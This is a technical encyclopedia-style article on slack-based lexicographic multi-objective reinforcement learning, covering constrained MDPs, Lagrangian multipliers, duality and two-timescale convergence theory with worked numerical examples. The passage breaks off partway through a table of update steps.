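# Slack-based lexicographic policy gradients and their convergence theory

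## Policies, returns and objectives in order of priority

Slack-based lexicographic policy gradients are reinforcement learning methods for tasks with several objectives in a fixed order of priority. In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a program that controls a robot, learns by trial and error which actions earn a high numerical reward. Most methods assume a single reward, but designers often have several objectives, some more important than others. A delivery robot, for example, should avoid collisions first and arrive quickly second. "Lexicographic" refers to dictionary order, where the second letter matters only between words that share the first. "Slack" is a small loss on a higher objective that the designer accepts so that lower ones can improve. A "policy gradient" is the direction in which training adjusts the agent's behaviour.

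Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) published the central algorithm in this subject, with a convergence proof, in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. They open with Isaac Asimov's three Laws of Robotics, a ranked list of duties. They argue that there is generally no straightforward way to write such a list as a single reward without sometimes giving the agent a reason to put a lower-ranked duty first.

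### Decision processes with one reward and with several

The usual model of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution over starting states, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor γ. At step t the agent observes the state s_t, takes an action a_t and receives a reward r_t. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on s_t and a_t. A policy π assigns a probability to every action in every state. It is deterministic if it always takes the same action in the same state, and stochastic otherwise.

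The return of a policy is its expected discounted sum of rewards:

J(π) = E[ r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + … ]

A discount factor below 1 makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one. A finite MDP with one reward always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state, a classical result included in the survey *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026). With several ranked rewards and some slack, an optimal policy of this kind may not exist.

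A multi-reward MDP is an MDP in which each step yields a list of m rewards instead of a single number. Every policy has m returns, J_1 to J_m, and J_1 has the highest priority. For a finite discounted MDP, the return vectors that stochastic policies can achieve form a convex polytope, a known result restated in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026). With two rewards, the polytope is a polygon or, in simple cases, a line segment.

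A task with one state and one step is enough to show most of what follows. The agent chooses between a careful action, with safety 1 and reward 0, and a quick action, with safety 0.9 and reward 1. Safety comes first. A policy is then a single number p, the probability of the quick action, and the returns are

J_1 = (1 − p) · 1 + p · 0.9 = 1 − 0.1p and J_2 = p.

As p runs from 0 to 1, the pair (J_1, J_2) moves along a straight line from (1, 0) to (0.9, 1).

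### The policy gradient and the actor-critic

In larger tasks the policy is typically a neural network with a vector of parameters θ. A policy gradient method estimates how the return changes with each parameter and moves θ a small step uphill. The difficulty is that a change of policy also changes which states the agent visits, and the agent does not know the transition function. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that the gradient contains no term for that change in the visited states. Experience collected by running the current policy therefore suffices to estimate it:

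∇J(θ) = E[ Σ_t γ^t G_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t; θ) ]

Here G_t is the discounted reward the agent collects from step t on. The factor ∇ log π(a_t | s_t; θ) is the direction in parameter space that makes the action a_t more likely, and G_t sets how far to move along it. Sutton and colleagues showed that, under conditions on the step sizes and the value estimate, this kind of ascent converges to a local optimum, which may not be the best policy overall.

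In the two-action task, let p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The formula gives slopes with respect to θ of p(1 − p) for J_2 and −0.1p(1 − p) for J_1. These slopes have opposite signs at every p strictly between 0 and 1, so any step that raises J_2 lowers J_1.

Individual samples are noisy. At p = 0.5 the true slope of J_1 is −0.025, but a sample of the quick action gives +0.45 and a sample of the careful action −0.5. Only the average over many samples reveals the small difference. Actor-critic methods reduce this noise with a second learned object. The actor is the policy, and the critic is an estimate V(s) of the return from state s under that policy. In place of G_t, the update uses the temporal-difference error

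δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

which is positive when a step turns out better than the critic's estimate and negative when it turns out worse. Belomestny and colleagues explain the need for it with a reward of 10, which is excellent in a state that usually yields 0 or 1 and poor in one that usually yields 100. An accurate critic in the two-action task at p = 0.5 has V = 0.95 for safety. The quick action then has an error of −0.05 and the careful action one of +0.05, and both samples give a slope of exactly −0.025. Real critics are less accurate, and their target moves whenever the policy changes. Konda and Tsitsiklis, in *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, therefore let the critic learn on a faster timescale than the actor, an arrangement that the 2022 algorithm extends to a whole ranking of objectives.

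Two actor-critic algorithms recur in this literature. OpenAI describes advantage actor-critic (A2C) as running several copies of the actor in parallel, waiting for all of them to finish a segment of experience, and then averaging over them to make one update. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO makes several updates from each batch of experience and discourages large departures from the old policy, either by clipping the ratio of new to old action probabilities or by penalising the divergence between the two policies.

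Such an algorithm performs gradient ascent on a training objective K_i, a differentiable quantity that it computes from samples and uses in place of the return J_i. The designer's priorities concern the returns, but the algorithm optimizes the K_i, so a guarantee about one applies to the other only to the extent that the two agree.

### Lexicographic order

When there are several returns, one policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every return and strictly better on at least one. This criterion leaves many pairs of policies unranked. In the two-action task, no policy dominates any other, because more speed always means less safety.

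Lexicographic order removes the ambiguity by comparing two policies on J_1 first, on J_2 only if they tie on J_1, on J_3 only if they tie on both, and so on. *Beyond the Lower Bound* (2025), which studies one-step choice problems with ranked objectives, points out that this is a total order, meaning that it can compare any two options.

Under strict lexicographic order, lower-priority objectives matter only when policies tie exactly on the higher ones, and exact ties are rare. In the two-action task, p = 0 is the only policy with J_1 = 1, so the second reward has no influence. Strict order would still choose p = 0 if the quick action earned a million, or if its safety were 0.999999. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) illustrates the same rigidity with an agent that must respect norms before it pursues reward. Three actions have norm values of 0, −1 and −0.2 and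 reward values of 10, 20 and 15. Strict order picks the first, although the third earns 50% more at a very small risk of violation. The paper's remedy is to allow a margin on the norm value. A margin of 0.2 is enough to admit the third action, 1 admits the second as well, and 0 restores the strict order.

### Policies that are optimal within slack

That margin applies to single actions in a single state. Skalse and colleagues define the corresponding idea for whole policies, by means of a sequence of shrinking sets. Let Π_0 be the set of all policies, and let ε_i ≥ 0 be the slack on return i. Then

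Π_i = { π ∈ Π_{i−1} : max_{π′ ∈ Π_{i−1}} J_i(π′) − J_i(π) ≤ ε_i }.

(The paper's printed version pairs Π_{i+1} with J_i, which is an indexing error; the version here pairs each set with its own return.) The procedure starts from all policies and keeps those whose J_1 is within ε_1 of the best. Among these, it finds the best J_2 and keeps the policies within ε_2 of it, then repeats this for each remaining return. The benchmark for J_2 is the best value among the policies kept in the first step, which may be far below the best value that any policy could reach. A larger ε_1 therefore also raises the standard for J_2. Slack leaves room to improve lower-priority returns, and the last return has none below it, so its slack is normally zero. If every slack is zero, the final set contains exactly the lexicographically optimal policies.

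Skalse and colleagues write τ for the slack that the algorithm applies during training. This slack need not equal the ε_i in their convergence theorem, because the ε_i also cover what the policy and critic networks cannot represent.

In the two-action task, the best J_1 is 1, at p = 0, and a policy is within the slack ε_1 of that value if 0.1p ≤ ε_1. Among these policies, J_2 = p is highest at the largest permitted p, which is min(10ε_1, 1).

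| Slack on safety, ε_1 | Chosen p | J_1 | J_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

Each 0.01 reduction in safety raises reward by 0.1 until p reaches 1, and slack beyond 0.1 has no effect. As long as the objectives conflict, maximising J_2 lowers J_1 to the minimum the slack permits. A designer should therefore expect to lose the full slack rather than treat it as a reserve for emergencies.

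The middle row also needs a stochastic policy. With a slack of 0.02, a deterministic policy has to take the careful action every time and earns nothing. A margin of 0.02 on individual actions has the same result, because the quick action is 0.1 less safe than the careful one. Sutton and colleagues observed that methods which learn only a value function and act greedily on it are oriented towards deterministic policies. A policy gradient method can represent p = 0.2 directly. The slack limits average safety, but one run in five still uses the less safe action, and whether that is acceptable is a separate question.

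### Slack and thresholds

A threshold is a fixed level that the designer sets in advance, while slack is relative to the best attainable value. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference with a journey. "At most 20% slower than the fastest route" is slack, and "within 30 minutes" is a threshold. If the fastest route takes 20 minutes, the slack allows 24 minutes and the threshold allows 30. If roadworks raise the fastest time to 40 minutes, the slack allows 48, and no route meets the threshold.

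A constrained MDP maximises one return subject to J_i ≥ d_i for fixed levels d_i, and it has no solution if any d_i is unreachable. Tercan and Prabhu instead keep the objectives in order of priority and clip each higher-priority one at its threshold. With a 30-minute threshold on journey time, all journeys under 30 minutes count as equally good on time. If there are none, the method compares routes on time alone and selects the fastest, here the 40-minute route.

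In the two-action task, a slack of 0.02 and a threshold of 0.98 select the same policy, but only because the highest attainable safety is 1. If both actions were less safe by 0.05, the slack would still give p = 0.2, but no policy would reach the threshold. Skalse and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer their slack-based approach when the designer wants as much safety as possible without knowing how much is attainable. A threshold suits a requirement whose level is set by the task, such as arriving in time to catch a train.

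The algorithm must find the best value before it can measure slack from it, and an error in this first stage adds to the loss that the designer agreed to. Suppose that training on safety stops early, at p = 0.1, so that the reference value is 0.99 instead of 1. A slack of 0.02 then allows safety to fall to 0.97, and p rises to 0.3.

### Why a fixed weighted sum gives a different answer

The commonest way to combine several rewards is to add them up with weights, which allows the use of any standard single-reward algorithm. In the two-action task, a weight w on safety gives

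wJ_1 + J_2 = w + (1 − 0.1w)p.

This is a straight line in p, so its maximum lies at an end. The best policy is p = 1 (always quick) when w is below 10 and p = 0 (always careful) when w is above 10, so changing w from 9.99 to 10.01 switches the agent from one to the other. At exactly w = 10 every p scores the same, so no weight makes p = 0.2 the only best policy.

The same happens in larger finite problems. A weighted sum of returns is linear, so its maximum over a polytope always includes a corner, though points along an edge or face may tie with it. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains that deterministic policies are therefore sufficient for a linear weighting. A limit on J_1 cuts through the polytope, and the best remaining point usually lies on the cut, between the old corners.

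Weights can reproduce the strict order in this task, since any w above 10 gives p = 0. But the threshold of 10 is the ratio of the reward gained to the safety lost, which the designer of a real system seldom knows beforehand. Tercan and Prabhu add that objectives such as money, time and carbon emissions often have no common unit. The 2022 algorithm learns the weight during training as a Lagrange multiplier, which rises while safety is below its permitted level and falls while it is above. With a slack of 0.02, the multiplier has to settle at 10, the only weight at which the weighted sum does not depend on p, and the limit on safety then fixes p at 0.2.

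## From strict order to slack, 1998 to 2015

In the 1970s, before slack was introduced, Mitten and Sobel developed planning methods for strict lexicographic order under the name ordinal dynamic programming. Wray (2019) points out in *Abstractions in Reasoning for Long-Term Autonomy* that lower objectives had little influence in these methods because policies rarely tie exactly on the higher ones. To give lower objectives more influence, later researchers created ties with a cut-off, then allowed a small loss on each decision, and finally allowed a loss in the whole policy's return.

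### A cut-off that creates ties

*Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gabor, Kalmar and Szepesvari, 1998) applied ranked objectives to reinforcement learning. Its main example is a donkey between two plates of food. While the donkey eats from one plate, a thief may empty the other. The donkey's first priority is to eat enough to survive, and its second is to lose as few plates as possible. Gabor and colleagues capped the food return at a critical level, R_crit, the amount needed to survive. All policies that reach R_crit therefore tie on food and are ranked by how few plates they lose.

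Let Q_i(s, a) be the value for objective i of taking action a in state s and following the best policy afterwards. In each state, the algorithm keeps the actions with the highest Q_1, then among those the actions with the highest Q_2, and so on. Skalse and colleagues identify the algorithm as a special case of their value-based method, with the tolerance set to zero.

R_crit is a threshold rather than a slack, but the donkey example ran into a difficulty that later arose with slack too. A condition on a whole return is hard to enforce one state at a time. Gabor and colleagues found no natural recursive equation for the return with a single cut-off at the end, so they applied the cut-off in every state. Suppose a policy leads with equal probability to a state with twice the critical amount of food and to a state with none. Ignoring discounting, it yields R_crit on average and meets the original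 criterion. The cut-off in each state first reduces the double portion to R_crit, so the average drops to half of R_crit and the policy appears to fail. Gabor and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation can lose optimal solutions.

### A small loss on each decision

*Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) added slack to lexicographic planning. Its example is a car that can drive itself on main roads but needs a human driver elsewhere. The objectives are to minimize journey time and driver fatigue. Their ranking depends on the state, with time first while the driver is attentive and fatigue first once the driver is tired. In the experiments, a slack of 10 seconds on the expected journey time lets the car choose a slightly slower route with more self-driving.

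The designer specifies a total slack ε_i for each return. The algorithm, lexicographic value iteration, converts it into an allowance δ_i for each single decision. (The paper itself writes δ_i for the total and η_i for the allowance per decision.) Like other planning methods, it needs to know the transition probabilities. It first computes the best value of every state for the first objective, by repeatedly updating each state's value from those of its successors. In each state it then deletes the actions that fall more than δ_1 short of the best one. It repeats both steps for the second objective with the actions that remain, and so on down the ranking:

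A_{i+1}(s) = { a ∈ A_i(s) : max_{a′ ∈ A_i(s)} Q_i(s, a′) − Q_i(s, a) ≤ δ_i }

Wray and colleagues set δ_i = (1 − γ)ε_i and prove that the final policy then loses at most ε_i on objective i from any starting state. They measure this loss against the best value attainable with the actions left in A_i(s).

The proof adds up a geometric series. Let V(s) be that best value and V^π(s) the value of the final policy π, which in every state takes an action within δ of the best. The loss from state s has two parts. The action taken now costs at most δ, and any loss from the next state s′ onwards counts with a discount of γ:

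V(s) − V^π(s) ≤ δ + γ E[ V(s′) − V^π(s′) ]

The same inequality holds at s′, at the state after it, and so on. Substituting each into the one before gives

V(s) − V^π(s) ≤ δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ).

With δ = (1 − γ)ε the right-hand side is ε, as the guarantee requires.

No smaller bound holds in general. Suppose the agent repeats the two-action task forever in a single state. Always taking the careful action gives a safety return of 1/(1 − γ). Taking the quick action once and the careful action ever after lowers this return by 0.1, so an allowance of 0.1 per decision permits the quick action. Because the state never changes, the rule permits the quick action at every step. A policy that always takes it has a safety return of 0.9/(1 − γ). Its shortfall from the best return is 0.1/(1 − γ), which equals the bound.

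With γ = 0.99, the best safety return is 100 and the quick policy gets 90, so an allowance of 0.1 per step leads to a total loss of 10. The agent gives up 10% of its safety both at each step and overall. A designer could mistake 0.1 for the limit on the whole return and be wrong by a factor of 100. The same factor appears in the value-based algorithm of Skalse and colleagues, where a tolerance of τ on action values can reduce the first return by up to τ/(1 − γ) in the limit.

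### Why the guarantee leaves little room

The bound allows for the worst case, in which every decision uses its whole allowance. Most policies stay far from this bound, but the filter evaluates each action separately, so it treats an action the agent would take once the same as one it would take forever.

If the car's planner used a discount factor of 0.99, a slack of 10 seconds on the journey would allow only 0.1 seconds at each junction. Suppose joining a motorway adds 4 seconds once and lets the car drive itself the rest of the way. The journey would stay well within the 10-second slack, but the filter would remove the turn onto the motorway. Wray and colleagues remark that users can relax the bound in practice. A larger allowance at each junction would keep the turn, but the guarantee would no longer hold for the designer's 10 seconds.

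The repeated two-action task shows how much return this can sacrifice. Suppose the designer accepts a total safety loss of 5 out of 100. The allowance per decision is then 0.05, so the filter removes the quick action and the second return is 0. A policy that took the quick action half the time would lose exactly 5 in safety and earn a second return of 50. The filtered policy's second return would still be 0 if the quick action earned a million per step instead of 1. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (2022), state the general result that filtering actions state by state can give a policy arbitrarily worse than the optimal one.

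It is hard to tell from the 2015 experiments how often this matters in practice. Wray and colleagues planned routes on road data from ten cities, with up to 3,608 states. On an ordinary processor, their algorithm took between 1.1 and 4.4 times as long as planning with a weighted sum. They mapped the chosen routes for an area north of Boston Common, which were more direct for an attentive driver and longer but autonomous for a tired one. Switching the ranking between the two conditions could produce this difference without any slack. The paper reports only one slack setting, so it is unclear what the 10 seconds of slack contributed.

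### Slack on the whole return

Later in 2015, Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein (2015), in *Revisiting Multi-Objective MDPs with Relaxed Lexicographic Preferences*, proposed solving such problems as a series of constrained MDPs, with the slack on the return of the complete policy. Miura and colleagues set out the procedure for costs. In terms of returns it runs as follows:

1. Maximise J_1 without constraints, and call the best value J_1*.
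2. Maximise J_2 subject to J_1 ≥ J_1* − ε_1, and call the best value J_2*.
3. Maximise J_3 subject to J_1 ≥ J_1* − ε_1 and J_2 ≥ J_2* − ε_2.
4. Continue in the same way, adding one constraint per objective. The policy from the last step is the answer.

This selects from the same shrinking sets of policies that define optimality within slack. Individual decisions have no separate slack limits, so a policy can use all its slack at one decision or spread it across several.

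Pineda and colleagues solved each step as a linear program. Its variables are x(s, a), the expected number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. In a discounted problem, a visit at step t counts as γ^t. Each return is then a linear function of x:

J_i = Σ_{s,a} x(s, a) R_i(s, a)

Further linear equations require the agent to enter each state as often as it leaves, allowing for the starting state and the discount. A slack constraint adds one more linear inequality. The solution gives the policy directly, with the probability of action a in state s equal to x(s, a) divided by the sum of x(s, b) over all actions b.

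In the repeated task with γ = 0.99, the only variables are x_c for the careful action and x_q for the quick action, which must sum to 100. The safety return is x_c + 0.9x_q = 100 − 0.1x_q, so step 1 gives J_1* = 100 at x_q = 0. With ε_1 = 5, step 2 maximises x_q subject to 100 − 0.1x_q ≥ 95. The solution is x_q = 50, so the policy takes the quick action with probability one half.

| Rule | Probability of quick action | J_1 | J_2 |
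|---|---|---|---|
| Strict order | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.05 per decision (guarantees a total loss of at most 5) | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.1 per decision | 1 | 90 | 100 |
| 5 on the whole return | 0.5 | 95 | 50 |

With this extra room, the optimal policy may have to randomise, whereas lexicographic value iteration always returns a deterministic policy. Miura and colleagues credit Pineda and colleagues with showing that requiring a deterministic policy makes the problem NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every large instance efficiently. Miura and colleagues add that a deterministic policy may still be worth finding when people need to interpret it.

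Slack on the whole return also gives weaker protection in rare situations. Wray distinguishes initial slack, which limits the loss from the starting state, from universal slack, which limits the loss from every state. The 2015 filter provides universal slack, and the chain of constrained problems provides initial slack. Suppose a delivery robot finds ice on the road in one run out of a hundred. An average slack of 0.1 allows it to lose 10 on every icy run if it loses nothing on the others. A limit of 0.1 from every state would forbid this. Wray calls initial slack much cleaner and easier to use, and treats universal slack mainly as a way to approximate it. For a safety objective, though, a designer might want universal slack for its own sake.

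Errors at one step carry over to the next. Miura and colleagues use solvers that approach the lowest possible cost from below, so the recorded optimum may be slightly below the true one and the next constraint slightly too tight. The final policy then leaves a little of its slack unused. A learning agent that stops early records an optimum that is worse than the true one, which makes the next constraint too loose.

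The linear program needs a model of the environment and a variable for every state and action. Miura and colleagues reduce the work with a heuristic search that examines only the relevant states. When the agent has no model, or the policy is a neural network, algorithms usually enforce the constraints with learned Lagrange multipliers instead.

### When the chain equals an ordinary constrained MDP

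The last step of a lexicographic problem is an ordinary constrained MDP with thresholds d_j = J_j* − ε_j. A designer who knew every J_j* beforehand could write down this MDP directly and skip the earlier steps. Wray describes the two formulations as graphs. The constraints in a constrained MDP form a fan, where each one applies directly to the final objective with its own fixed threshold, while those in a lexicographic problem form a chain, where each threshold depends on the solutions before it.

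Skalse and colleagues call lexicographic optimisation of two rewards "qualitatively different" from maximising one under a constraint on the other. They are right when the designer must choose the threshold without knowing what is attainable. Suppose the designer of the repeated task believes the best safety return is 96, is willing to give up 5, and so sets the threshold at 91. The true best is 100, so the constrained agent takes the quick action 90% of the time and lowers the safety return to 91, whereas an agent with a slack of 5 would stop at 95.

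Unlike a threshold, which may be impossible to meet, slack guarantees that a finite discounted problem has a solution, because a policy that is optimal at one step satisfies every constraint of the next. Miura and colleagues use this argument to prove that an optimal policy exists for tasks that end at a goal, provided that some policy is certain to reach the goal and that failing to reach it has infinite cost on the first objective.

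Fixed thresholds can also conflict. In the repeated task, a safety return of at least 95 requires x_q ≤ 50, and a second return of at least 80 requires x_q ≥ 80. The agent can meet either threshold but not both, so the constrained MDP has no solution. If the objectives are ranked, the designer can instead find the longest run of objectives from the top whose thresholds a single policy can meet. The designer tests the first threshold alone, then the first two together, and so on until a test fails. Here the second test fails, so the agent keeps the safety return at 95 or above and raises the second return as far as it can, to 50. The clipped objectives of Tercan and Prabhu lead to the same policy, because all policies with a safety return of 95 or more tie on the first objective.

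Adding a threshold can never make an impossible combination possible, so a binary search also works. For 16 objectives, it takes at most five tests instead of 16. It finds the longest run of thresholds, starting from the highest priority, that can be met together. This need not be the largest number of thresholds that can be met. If the second threshold cannot be met but the first and third are compatible, the search stops after the first. The agent then gets as close as it can to the second threshold, and the third objective only breaks ties.

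### Priority folded into a single reward

Some recent work tries to avoid constraints altogether by writing the ranking into one reward. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to write research proposals, which a second model marks against a checklist of nine yes-or-no items. Five are primary, such as feasibility and method, and four are secondary, such as writing and length. The paper describes lexicographic methods as satisfying primary objectives before considering secondary ones. With P primary and S secondary items met, its reward is

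r = P if P ≥ 4, and r = P + S otherwise.

This formula can reverse the intended order. A proposal that meets all five primary items scores 5, while one that meets only three of them and all four secondary items scores 7, the highest possible score. If the second proposal then meets a fourth primary item, its score drops to 4. In the paper's tests, the trained model's first drafts met an average of about 1.5 primary items, so the plain sum, which weights all nine items equally, applied to most of them. After one round of feedback the average was about 3.2, close to the point where the score drops. A reward of 5P + S would rank individual proposals correctly, because one primary item would outweigh all four secondary ones. But it would not give strict priority to the average number of primary items, which is what a return measures. Losing one primary item in every ten proposals while gaining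 one secondary item in each would raise the average reward by 0.5.

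## Constrained reinforcement learning and learning at several speeds, 1997 to 2019

For agents without a model of their environment, the 2022 algorithm replaces the linear programs of 2015 with two older tools, Lagrangians and stochastic approximation theory. A Lagrangian turns each constraint into a penalty whose weight the agent learns. Stochastic approximation theory gives conditions under which an agent can learn several quantities at once from noisy samples. By 2019, several algorithms had combined these tools to handle constraints with fixed thresholds.

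### The Lagrangian and its multiplier

Suppose the designer wants the highest J_2 subject to one constraint, J_1 ≥ d. The Lagrangian takes the margin by which a policy meets the constraint, weights it by a multiplier λ ≥ 0, and adds it to the objective:

L(π, λ) = J_2(π) + λ(J_1(π) − d)

For a fixed λ, this is an ordinary weighted sum of the two returns, less the constant λd. The multiplier moves in the opposite direction to the margin, with a step size β:

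λ ← max(0, λ − β(J_1(π) − d))

λ rises when safety is below d and falls when it is above d. Taking the maximum with 0 prevents a negative λ, which would reward the agent for being unsafe.

In the two-action task with d = 0.98, the Lagrangian L is p + λ(0.02 − 0.1p). The dual function g(λ) is the highest value of L over all policies. A policy that meets the constraint has a margin of at least zero, so its L is at least as large as its J_2, and g(λ) is therefore never below the best J_2 that the constraint permits. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimizes this upper bound. As with a fixed weight, the best policy switches from always quick to always careful at λ = 10, so g(λ) is 1 − 0.08λ below 10 and 0.02λ above it. Its minimum is 0.2, at λ = 10, where the two lines meet.

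The best permitted J_2 is also 0.2, at p = 0.2, so the duality gap, which is the difference between the lowest upper bound and the best permitted return, is zero. The pair p = 0.2 and λ = 10 is a saddle point of L because no other policy gives a higher L when λ = 10, and no other λ gives a lower L when p = 0.2. The policy at a saddle point solves the constrained problem. Proofs about gradient methods can usually establish only a local saddle point, where the policy has to be the best only among its neighbours.

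If the agent can use only deterministic policies, the best permitted J_2 is 0. The dual function stays the same, because L always has a maximum at p = 0 or p = 1. The lowest bound is therefore still 0.2, and the gap is 0.2.

Slater's condition requires at least one policy to satisfy every constraint with strict inequality. The two-action task meets it because the careful action has a safety of 1, which is above the required 0.98. When the condition fails, there may be no finite multiplier that solves the problem. One example is maximising x subject to −x² ≥ 0, which only x = 0 satisfies. The Lagrangian x − λx² is highest at x = 1/(2λ), which violates the constraint for every finite λ. Relaxing the constraint to −x² ≥ −τ gives the solution x = √τ with λ = 1/(2√τ), so the multiplier grows as τ shrinks, from 5 at τ = 0.01 to 50 at τ = 0.0001.

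Lexicographic problems have this difficulty by construction, because no policy can do better than a constraint that holds safety at its best attainable value. Skalse and colleagues give this as their reason for making the slack τ positive, so the slack has a technical purpose as well as the designer's practical one. When the higher objective is curved near its maximum, as −x² is, a very small slack needs a very large multiplier.

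### Why the duality gap is zero

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the duality gap is zero if the rewards are bounded, Slater's condition holds and the agent can use any stochastic policy. The standard zero-gap theorems of convex optimisation do not apply directly to this problem, because returns are generally not concave functions of the policy.

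Their proof relies on the discounted visit counts that Pineda and colleagues used as variables. For any two policies, some policy has exactly the average of their counts, and because returns are linear in the counts, its returns are the average of theirs. The best J_2 at a threshold halfway between two others is therefore at least the average of the best J_2 at those two. This makes the best J_2 a concave function of the threshold, and by a known theorem, concavity and Slater's condition together imply a zero gap. In the two-action task, the best J_2 is 10(1 − d) for d between 0.9 and 1. The multiplier is the steepness of this line, 10, which is the reward lost per unit of extra safety.

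*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) infers from this theorem that constrained reinforcement learning seems no harder than the ordinary kind, apart from finding the multipliers, which is relatively simple. But in the two-action task, all policies tie at λ = 10, and a slightly wrong multiplier can give a policy far outside the constraint. At λ = 9.9, the dual function is 0.208, almost the right value, but the maximising policy always takes the quick action and its safety is only 0.9.

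A neural network cannot represent every policy exactly, which Paternain and colleagues address in a second theorem. Suppose that for any policy the network can produce one whose action probabilities differ from it by at most e in total in every state. Let B_0 be the largest size of the reward being maximised, B the largest size of the constrained rewards, and Λ the sum of the multipliers for a slightly stricter version of the problem. The lowest value of the network's dual function is then below the true optimum by at most

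(B_0 + ΛB) · e/(1 − γ).

In the repeated two-action task with γ = 0.99 and a safety threshold of 95, the optimum is 50, the rewards are at most 1 and the multiplier is 10. An error e of 0.001 lowers this optimum by at most 1.1, and an error of 0.01 lowers it by at most 11, or 22%. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that commonly used networks are often not this flexible, because they output only the mean of an action distribution and sometimes its variance.

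Their third theorem shows that alternating between maximising the Lagrangian and updating the multiplier brings the dual function close to its optimum, in a number of updates inversely proportional to the chosen tolerance. The theorem assumes that the reinforcement learning step comes within a fixed error of the global maximum for every multiplier, but policy gradient methods generally guarantee only a local maximum.

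The paper tests the theory on a grid with two bridges to the goal, where the agent must avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap effectively vanished when an exact shortest-path solver performed the maximisation, and shrank more slowly when a single policy gradient step replaced the solver. The gap grew when the researchers merged neighbouring cells so that the policy treated them alike, and with the coarsest grid the agent could not learn a successful policy.

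### Step sizes for noisy updates

So far the returns have been known exactly, but a learning agent sees only samples. Suppose a critic estimates the safety of the two-action policy with p = 0.5. Each sample y_n is 1 or 0.9 with equal probability, and the true mean is 0.95. After each sample the critic moves its estimate part of the way towards it:

x_n = x_{n−1} + α_n(y_n − x_{n−1})

With α_n = 1/n, the estimate is the average of all samples so far, which converges to 0.95. With a constant step of 0.1, the estimate does not converge because it keeps reacting to the latest samples, and it fluctuates around 0.95 with a standard deviation of about 0.011. With α_n = 1/n², the steps shrink so fast that the first sample's share of the total weight never falls below half. If that sample was 0.9, the estimate settles at 0.925 on average instead of 0.95.

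Stochastic approximation theory therefore usually requires two conditions:

Σ α_n = ∞ and Σ α_n² < ∞

The first condition, that the step sizes have an infinite sum, ensures that the updates can cover the distance to the solution from any starting point. The second, that their squares have a finite sum, keeps the total variance from the noise finite. Step sizes of 1/n^c, where n is the update number, meet both conditions when c is above 1/2 and at most 1.

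Most convergence proofs in this field compare the noisy updates with a differential equation. The update has the form x ← x + α_n(f(x) + noise), where f is the average direction of movement and the noise averages to zero. In the example above, f(x) = 0.95 − x. The running total of the step sizes, T, serves as a clock. In each unit of T, f moves x by an amount that does not shrink as training goes on. The noise contributes a variance proportional to the sum of the squared steps in that unit, which tends to zero. Late in training, the path of x therefore follows the solution of dx/dT = f(x). Because the steps sum to infinity, T grows without bound, and x has time to reach an equilibrium of the equation. For a policy gradient, f is the slope of the return, so the equilibria are points where the slope is zero, which may be only local optima.

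The argument also assumes that the updates stay bounded. Borkar and Meyn (2000), in *The O.D.E. Method for Convergence of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning*, derived this property from the stability of a related differential equation. Vidyasagar (2026) states in *Convergence of Two Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* that their condition can never hold when f grows more slowly than linearly. Constrained reinforcement learning algorithms often enforce boundedness by moving any parameter that leaves a fixed region back to the nearest point inside it.

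### Two speeds

A multiplier and a policy each depend on the other, which changes while they learn. Borkar (1997), in *Stochastic approximation with two time scales*, analysed pairs of updates in which one variable learns faster than the other. Let x be the fast variable, with step α_n, and y the slow one, with step β_n:

x ← x + α_n(f(x, y) + noise)

y ← y + β_n(h(x, y) + noise)

Both step sizes meet the two conditions above, and the ratio β_n/α_n tends to zero. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, give a short version of the argument:

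1. Write the slow step β_n as α_n · (β_n/α_n). Measured on the fast variable's clock, the speed of y tends to zero. The fast variable therefore behaves as if y were constant, and settles at an equilibrium x*(y).
2. Measured on the slow variable's clock, x has ever more time to settle before y changes noticeably. The slow variable therefore behaves as if x were always at x*(y), and follows dy/dT = h(x*(y), y).
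3. If this second equation has a stable equilibrium y*, the pair converges to x*(y*) and y* with probability one.

The theorem also requires x*(y) to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a change in y moves x*(y) by at most a fixed multiple of that change. The two-action task fails this requirement because the best p jumps from 1 to 0 as λ passes 10. The updates may then oscillate instead of settling.

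A problem with a curved objective shows the argument at work. Let the agent maximise −½(x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1. Without the constraint the best x is 2, and with it the best x is 1. The Lagrangian is −½(x − 2)² + λ(1 − x), which gives the updates

x ← x + α_n(2 − x − λ) and λ ← max(0, λ + β_n(x − 1)).

For a fixed λ, the fast equation leads x to 2 − λ. Substituting this into the slow update gives dλ/dT = 1 − λ, so λ and x both tend to 1. The table shows the updates without noise from x = λ = 0, with α_n = 1/n^(2/3) and β_n = 1/(2n). Each row uses the old values of both variables to compute the new ones.

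| Update n | α_n | β_n | x | λ | Fast target, 2 − λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
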